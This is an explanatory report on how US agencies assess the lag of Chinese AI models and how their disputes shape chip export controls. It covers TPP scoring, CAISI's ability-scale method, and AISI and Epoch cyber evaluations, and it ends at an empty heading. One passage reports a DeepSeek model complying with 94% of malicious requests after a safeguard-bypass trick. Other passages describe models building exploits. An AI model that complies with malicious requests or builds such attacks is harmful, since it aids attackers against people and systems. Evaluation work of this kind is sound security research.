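# How US government agencies assess China's frontier AI and how their disagreements shape export controls

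## The agencies, the controls and what they disagree about

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but the agencies that share the work disagree about how tight the restrictions should be. The disagreement became public in November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in data centres outside China, but the Commerce Department, which writes and enforces the controls, had resisted. Commerce published a rule on 16 November that was described in its own text as written "by and at" the direction of Treasury and the Council, Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) reported in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*. President Donald Trump told reporters the same day that tighter controls could cause a "blow-up with China", and said, "I understand both sides of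 it".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that "Treasury, War, USTR, and State" had for months favoured blacklisting Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, "but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). (War is the administration's name for the Defense Department; USTR is the US Trade Representative, who negotiates trade agreements.) Six unnamed officials told Caputo and Curi (2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*) that Trump approved action against diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held it up, warning of a trade war. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. The Senate Banking Committee wants to question Lutnick, who agreed to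 appear, withdrew, and then agreed to a rescheduled hearing, according to a White House official quoted by Politico and cited in *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

The two secretaries' positions are closer than their quarrel suggests. Four days after the rule, Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restriction (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). His complaint was about diversion and rented chips.

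### Why chips, and what a licence does

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, depends on data, skilled researchers and compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. Compute is the input Washington is best placed to withhold, because data and ideas cross borders easily, while chips are physical objects that an inspector can count. Only a few companies design the best chips, and China cannot yet make enough of its own. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis critical of the sales, put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026.

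The official reason for the chip controls is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau in charge of exports with both civilian and military uses, first imposed them in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that advanced chips and supercomputers help a country develop nuclear weapons, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all of them. Officials can doubt either step in this argument, from chips to models or from models to weapons.

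The basic tool is a licence requirement, which means an exporter must get permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before sending a listed item to a listed destination. This differs from a ban because BIS can approve applications, and its review policy sets how it decides. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant makes an unusual case. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China. It attached conditions to the change and kept the licence requirement.

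By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report summarised by PBS News. Two months later the head of BIS, Commerce Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Using the approvals to measure China's new compute therefore overstates it, at least up to that date.

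Other controls depend on the buyer rather than the item. The Entity List, which the press usually calls a blacklist, names foreign parties that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself operates in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

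Most of the chips in question come from factories outside the United States. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and other firms build them into servers, often elsewhere in Asia. American law reaches such goods in three ways:

- Goods of US origin stay under US rules after they leave the country, so a resale from Singapore to China can need a licence from Washington.
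- A foreign product falls under the rules if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. Below that share, called the *de minimis* level, it escapes.
- The foreign direct product rule covers items made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so this rule catches most advanced chips whatever their American content.

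*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November 2026 rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The new rule also removes the *de minimis* exemption for chips bound for the data centres it restricts.

All these controls apply to goods that move or change hands. A Chinese company that rents time on chips in a foreign data centre receives no goods. The November rule addresses this gap, known as remote access.

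### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number, and the number it uses is total processing performance, or TPP. In its simplest form:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the amount of memory that the chip uses to hold each number in a calculation. As the Institute for Progress explains, AI chips commonly work with 4, 8 or 16 bits, and fewer bits bring more speed at the price of more calculation errors. Multiplying by bit length offsets this. A chip that does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score either way. (The regulation's own formula counts paired multiply-and-add steps and doubles them. A manufacturer's data sheet already counts each pair as two operations, so the result is the same.)

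Take the H20, which Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, and the H200. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) lists 296 trillion operations per second for the H20 and 3,958 trillion for the H200. The H200 number needs a correction first. It assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the entries in a table of numbers because they are zero, whereas BIS counts performance without the shortcut. Halving gives 1,979. At 8 bits:

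- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

*How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the same scores apart from rounding, 2,368 for the H20 and 15,840 for the H200. The H200 therefore scores about 6.7 times as high.

Nvidia deliberately gave the H20 a low score to fit under the limits that BIS set in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware. Those limits also covered performance density, roughly the TPP packed into a given area of silicon. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips within a TPP limit of 21,000 and a separate limit on memory speed, and the H200 meets both. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimated that policy changes proposed at the time could shrink the performance gap that US controls create from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first figure is again 6.7 times the second, as one would expect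 if the H200 replaced the H20 as the best chip on sale.

TPP measures a single chip's theoretical peak performance. It leaves out software and memory speed, which often limits how fast a finished model can answer. Huawei's 910C scores 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's score, but the Institute for Progress argues that the real gap is wider because Huawei's software malfunctions more, especially in large clusters. A per-chip limit also doesn't stop a buyer from purchasing more chips. The same Institute for Progress analysis estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build training supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 50% extra cost.

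### Who takes part, and what each body asks

Commerce's general mission is to promote American business, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also makes it the main regulator of dual-use exports. Under the Act, controls must protect national security, but officials must first consider their effect on the American economy. BIS therefore asks whether a given sale is dangerous enough to justify stopping it. Critics say that under Kessler the bureau has leaned towards approving sales. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in The Information that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 exports, sometimes over other agencies' objections. A BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that H200 licensing follows the January rule, which sets stricter national security requirements for applicants, and that the bureau has been open with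 Congress about both approvals and rejections.

Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests what AI models, including Chinese ones, can do. CAISI has no power over exports, and its findings on a Chinese model's capabilities do not by themselves change any licence.

Defense, State and Energy sit with Commerce on the End-User Review Committee, which votes on the Entity List. Defense asks whether a chip or a customer would strengthen China's armed forces, and by law it publishes its own list of companies with military ties. Commerce and Defense can see the same company very differently. The approvals up to May 2026 included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent, though Defense has identified both companies as having military ties. State conducts foreign policy and asks how allies and Beijing will respond. Energy maintains the nuclear arsenal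 and runs laboratories with some of the world's largest supercomputers, so it asks whether the hardware would help someone design or simulate weapons.

Treasury has no regular seat on the committee, which consults it "when appropriate", according to *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). Treasury manages the government's finances, enforces financial sanctions and chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment, so it would ordinarily ask how a measure affects markets and who backs a company. The legal missions of Defense and Commerce predict their positions fairly well, but Treasury's mission does not explain why it led the push for tighter chip controls in 2026. Curi and Caputo point to a personal rivalry between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick that began when both sought the Treasury job.

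The Justice Department prosecutes people who break the rules. It considers what it can prove in court, including whether a seller knew where the chips were going, while other departments may act on suspicion. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), drawing on CNN, dates the Justice and Commerce investigation of Megaspeed to 2024.

The intelligence agencies, under the Director of National Intelligence, collect and assess information about what China has, what it intends and who is helping it. By convention they inform policy and leave the decisions to others, but that convention may have weakened in practice. A source told Caputo and Curi that the director, Jay Clayton, joined Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in pressing Commerce to act.

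Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president and coordinate the departments, which includes checking whether their actions together carry out the president's policy. Its staff issue no licences and ordinarily write no export rules, which is why the wording of the November rule drew attention. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Waldvogel and colleagues that the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". Marco Rubio is both Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, so one person heads two of the offices that favour tighter controls.

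### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.
- **October 2023:** BIS introduces the TPP limits and extends the controls to more countries and to Chinese-owned firms abroad.
- **December 2024:** Bureau of Industry and Security officials add controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.
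- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration halts H20 sales to China, then reverses itself three months later (Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **November 2025:** BIS suspends for one year a rule extending controls to affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025)).
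- **December 2025:** Trump approves H200 sales to China, with a 25% surcharge.
- **January 2026:** BIS moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review.
- **5 November 2026:** Trump approves action against chip diversion for the third time that year, according to unnamed officials.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS files the rule on remote access, which takes effect three days later.
- **17 November 2026:** Nvidia says that it has stopped shipping its approved chips to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).
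- **23 November 2026:** Commerce adds Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List.

### Four questions in one dispute

Officials usually argue about several questions at once when they debate chip controls: how far behind China is, what it would do with better AI, whether the controls slow it down, and what downsides they have. The answers to these questions are largely independent. For example, an official can think China is far behind and want strict controls to keep it there, or think it is close and conclude that the controls have failed.

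How far China trails is partly a matter of measurement. Analysts express the gap as a capability lag, the number of months by which one country's best models trail another's on a set of tests. The result depends on which tests they choose and whether they count unreleased models. A lag in models is also different from a lag in chips.

What China would do with better AI is harder to observe. BIS asserted in 2023 that China wants advanced chips and AI models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. By late 2026 a second worry was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI with decreasing human involvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places it at the center of the debate. If the process gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead of a few months matters a great deal, as does anything that protects it, but the case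 for urgency is weaker if the effects arrive gradually.

Whether controls slow China depends mostly on how many chips Chinese factories can make. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The estimate assumes that imported chips add to China's own production rather than replace it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also argues for keeping the controls. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has argued instead that selling less powerful chips keeps China dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell speeds up its own industry. Rhodium Group modelled strict enforcement and estimated an American lead of 5 to 17 times in 2030, depending on how quickly China expands chip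 production.

The downsides include lost sales, friction with allies and retaliation. China's foreign ministry called the November rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. According to the officials, Lutnick argued that acting would start a trade war, but did not argue that Megaspeed was innocent or that the chips did not matter. The others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump also described the split as one over relations with China, with one adviser who "wants to be friendly with China" and another who wants a "blowup". Neither description covers how capable Chinese AI is or whether the controls work.

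## Testing how far Chinese models lag behind American ones

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, is responsible for measuring how good Chinese AI models are. In May 2026, it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results put the model about two months behind. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

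### How test scores become a lag in months

V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. CAISI ran it on cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The table compares its scores with those of two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Area | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
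|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
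| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI built PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI also used a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen. Keeping tasks private matters because a model can learn the answers to public ones during training, and its score then overstates its ability.

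A plain average of these percentages would mislead. Five extra points on a nearly solved test may take more ability than twenty on a harder one, and older models never took some of the newer tests. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method from exam design. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together from the record of right and wrong answers. The formula is:

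P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten (the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). In those units:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

Suppose every task on some test has a difficulty of 1,000, and a Chinese model that came out in April 2026 solves 24% of them. Its odds are 0.24 / 0.76, or about 0.32. That is 10 to the power of −0.5, so the model's ability is 0.5 × 400 = 200 points below the difficulty, at 800. Now suppose that American models solve these shares of the same tasks:

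- August 2025 model: 24%, so its ability is 800
- February 2026 model: 50%, so its ability is 1,000
- April 2026 model: 82%, so its ability is about 1,260

The Chinese model matches an American model that is eight months older, so the lag is eight months.

The example uses invented tasks, but the abilities are close to the real ones. CAISI put V4 Pro at 800, give or take 28 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. It judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also had to estimate how difficult the real tasks were, using results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including tests outside the main nine. It then drew a trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the lines were also roughly eight months apart.

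A lag measured in months depends on how fast the leading models improve as well as on the size of the gap. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. American models took about eight months to improve by that much. If they had improved half as fast, the same gap would have been a lag of sixteen months.

The formula also gives each model a single ability score, although V4 Pro's skills are very uneven. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scored less than half as high on hacking problems. The overall lag of eight months therefore combines very small gaps in some areas with wide gaps in others.

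### What CAISI has found since 2025

CAISI published the first evaluation in the series in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which tested security and political content as well as skill. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every performance test and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In its announcement, CAISI compared scores but did not estimate the lag in months.

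Two months later Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. V4 Pro followed in April 2026, and Z.ai, another Beijing developer, released GLM-5.2 in June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. These comparisons imply that GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four months in cyber.

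The drop in the estimated gap from eight months to six within a few weeks may partly reflect a change in the mix of tests. The July results for GLM-5.2 leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did poorly, and add a new hacking test. In the May evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to five areas covered by nine benchmarks. ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark in its area, so it counted for about as much as the three mathematics tests combined. On PortBench, which both evaluations used, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro (42% against 44%).

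CAISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, with its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published preliminary results in late July, covering only hacking. Their main test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the institutes did not name. Kimi K3 never reached the top level, full control of the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

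The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best American models did so in six and seven.

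A difference of 44 percentage points may represent a lag of only a few months. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, published the same month, CAISI recorded 40.7% on ExploitBench for GPT-5.5, which dates from April, and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the highest score in that assessment. American scores were rising so fast that a model only slightly behind in time could score far lower. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one July publication and, as The Decoder reported, 24.4% in the other. The institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3 and warned that their estimate of its cyber ability was less certain than usual because it came from one benchmark.

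CAISI published another cyber assessment on 17 September, this time of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by the American developer Anthropic, reports that CAISI found the model to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Estimates from outside the US government

AISI published its own estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular hacking skill, with five attempts per task, and on cyber ranges, including The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, which puts it four months behind. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.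 AISI therefore estimates that open models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI returned to the question on 8 December with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers three new ranges with stronger security measures than before. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag on these ranges is about four months. AISI judged that the gap had broadly held, but the evidence is thin. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that on one small network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest range, although two newer OpenAI models had already done so.

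In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October it reported a longer lag on a separate cyber index. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

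The shortest recent estimate, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high as the open model on a general index to the release of the open model's weights.

| Source | Published | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
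| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open models | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release of weights |
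| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | About 4 months |

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag and Epoch AI's estimate of four months both date from May 2026 and cover roughly the same generation of models. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they used different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. CAISI's estimate fits the range for private tests, and Epoch AI's fits the range for public tests.

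Trends depend even more on the choice of test than single estimates do. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated one popular index and projected that the gap would close on that date. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag had risen from around three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

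The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and had not changed since. When researchers count a lag back from today, it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. Epoch AI's cyber figure may include some of this growth. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe GLM-5.3 as level with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", but they were writing in October about a model from August. If they counted from October, the lag at release was nearer to AISI's lower figure. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 was third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

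The measured gap also depends on whether a comparison includes models that the public can't use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and including it widens the gap. CAISI left such models out of its V4 Pro comparison. Raschka did too, and pointed out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This applies to both Chinese and American companies, so the lag between the two countries' best models, released or not, could be longer or shorter than the published figures.

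AISI, Epoch AI and Raschka compare open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons largely coincided because the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. But if a Chinese company kept its strongest model closed, an estimate based on open models would leave it out. American open models do worse than Chinese ones. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

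### Private tests and costs

CAISI relies on private tests such as PortBench, so outsiders cannot see the tasks, judge whether they favour American models, or rerun them. In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description later. It answers the suspicion that it picked tests to make China look bad by saying that it fixed the overall set before seeing the results. That rules out choosing tests by their outcome, though a set chosen in advance can still favour one side.

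The 17-benchmark analysis gives CAISI some independent support, because it found the same difference between private and public tests. The cause is less clear. Chinese developers may train on material close to the public tests, or private tests may tend to be newer and harder, with weaker models falling behind on any hard test. V4 Pro's scores offer some evidence for the second explanation, since its widest gap to GPT-5.5 was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public.

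Scores also depend on how testers run a model. AISI said it had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it also used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores fell by 5–10%.

In September 2025 CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in May 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than the American model GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

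These figures depend heavily on which American model V4 Pro is compared with. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than V4 Pro or charged much more per token (the small unit of text by which developers bill), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It also counted only tasks that both models solved. AISI got a very different result when it compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, an older closed model of similar hacking ability. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's comparison helps customers find the cheapest model that is good enough, but AISI's is better for judging how far the price of last year's best hacking ability has fallen, which matters more for security.

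Cost also affects the measured lag. CAISI and AISI give every model the same token limit on a task. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. With equal dollar budgets, the Chinese model could have made dozens of attempts for each American one. Some of those would have succeeded where the average attempt failed, so the measured gap would probably have been smaller.

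### A testing unit inside Commerce

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that this showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The statement is a defensible description of the scores, but it is also a sales pitch for American models. A wide gap also suits Commerce because it suggests that the department's policies are working and makes selling chips to China look less risky.

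There is little sign that this interest has changed the measurements. AISI answers to a different government, yet in July 2026 its short hacking tasks and CAISI's cyber tests matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model, Opus 4.6. CAISI has also published results that weaken the case for American dominance, including V4 Pro's low cost and the finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. It publishes its formula, confidence intervals and most of its scores, so outsiders can challenge its results.

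The department has more room for influence in deciding which results to publish and how to present them. For example, the Kimi K3 results came out a week after the model's launch and covered only hacking, where the American lead was large. They showed Kimi K3 far behind in the same month that the general index ranked it third in the world. Both were true, and the institutes called their work preliminary and explained that the way Moonshot's model was hosted had limited which tests they could run. But an official who read only the headline would have inferred a much wider gap than one who read the ranking.

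### What a lag does not measure

The danger can grow even when the lag stays the same. AISI's estimate of the lag barely changed between July and December 2026, but models that anyone can download became much better at hacking because the whole field had advanced. Epoch AI's testers used GLM-5.3, the model they placed six to seven months behind on cyber, to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. For someone defending a network, whether a model can build such attacks matters more than how long ago an American model first could. Martin reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

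Benchmarks also test one copy of a model at a time, while a country's power depends partly on how many copies it can run. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model and used the same share of their chips to run it, the United States could run about seven times as many copies. That ratio depends on chip supply, so it can change even if the lag between the countries' models stays the same.

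A lag also doesn't show who uses the models, or for what. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-run course of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue pays for further investment. Military use is even harder to infer. An army that puts an eight-month-old model into its planning, logistics and weapons may gain more than one that has access to the newest model but barely uses it. CAISI's benchmarks test tasks such as programming, mathematics and hacking, and a high score doesn't show that China's armed forces have adopted the model.

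## What intelligence and defence agencies say about Chinese AI

American intelligence agencies study what China intends to do with AI, which benchmarks cannot measure. In March 2025 they judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become "the world's most influential AI power" by 2030. A year later they called China the most capable competitor in AI. They did not estimate in either assessment how many months China lags behind the United States, and their public judgements are much less precise than CAISI's test scores.

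Both judgements come from the annual threat assessment, which the Director of National Intelligence presents to Congress on behalf of 18 intelligence agencies and offices. The Defense Department also reports to Congress every year on China's armed forces.

### The threat assessments of 2025 and 2026

The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), says China "almost certainly" has a strategy to lead the world in AI. Analysts reserve that phrase for odds of 95–99%, but here it applies only to the strategy's existence, and the Chinese government had already announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The agencies gave no odds that the strategy would succeed, although its chance of success matters more for export controls than its existence.

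They were less sure about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They judged that it "probably" (a 55–80% chance) planned to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks".

In the 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) moved AI from the chapter on China to a chapter on technology. The agencies still described China's goal as global leadership in AI by 2030, but they dropped "almost certainly" and used no other probability words in the passage on AI. A flat statement usually signals more certainty than a hedged one, but the agencies cited no new evidence about China's aim, so the change may only be one of style.

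The content changed more. The agencies wrote that AI had already influenced targeting in recent wars, and that China was "driving AI adoption at scale" at home and abroad. Their discussion of AI dropped the forecast about fake news and impersonation, and Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the assessment skips disinformation. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had announced in 2025 plans to shrink the office that tracked foreign influence campaigns. The omission may reflect her priorities as much as any change in Chinese behaviour.

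Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, saw a structural shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power. Reviewers in The National Interest (2026) were mostly favourable but complained that the agencies had hedged on the most pressing threats, such as a crisis over Taiwan. On AI, the agencies seem to have hedged too little, so a reader can't tell which statements rest on strong evidence.

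### The Pentagon's report on China's armed forces

The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), published on 23 December, comes closer to the question that CAISI tests. The department wrote that Chinese companies and universities made progress in 2024 on language models, including reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It judged that this progress "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American models, but gave no number or probability for that judgement. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) put the judgement in its headline.

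The judgement was already old when it appeared, since it described 2024 and CAISI had published its first scores for DeepSeek three months earlier. It does, however, link models to chips. The department wrote that a shortage of high-performance chips still constrained Chinese AI companies in 2024, and it described five ways in which they were trying to get round it:

- getting better performance from weaker chips
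- stockpiling chips and components before new controls took effect
- buying foreign chips through shell companies and intermediaries
- investing in Chinese chip factories
- acquiring foreign expertise and designs, legally or illegally, in order to copy them

The department cited DeepSeek and its parent company as an example of stockpiling, and estimated that they held about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

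The report is hard to compare with the previous year's because the format changed. The earlier edition ran to nearly 200 pages and, according to Biometric Update's *China's use of AI, biometrics pose significant, persistent threats, DOD says*, covered AI in military modernisation, national security and influence operations. The new one has fewer than 70 pages before its appendix. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, says the new edition concentrates on new developments and leaves out general background, so the department may still believe earlier findings that are missing from it.

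The report also has two different tones, so officials on either side of the dispute over chip sales could quote it. In the preface, the department describes relations with China as stronger than they have been in years and promises not to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" the country. A page later, it warns that China's military buildup has made the American homeland "increasingly vulnerable".

### What China's armed forces do with AI

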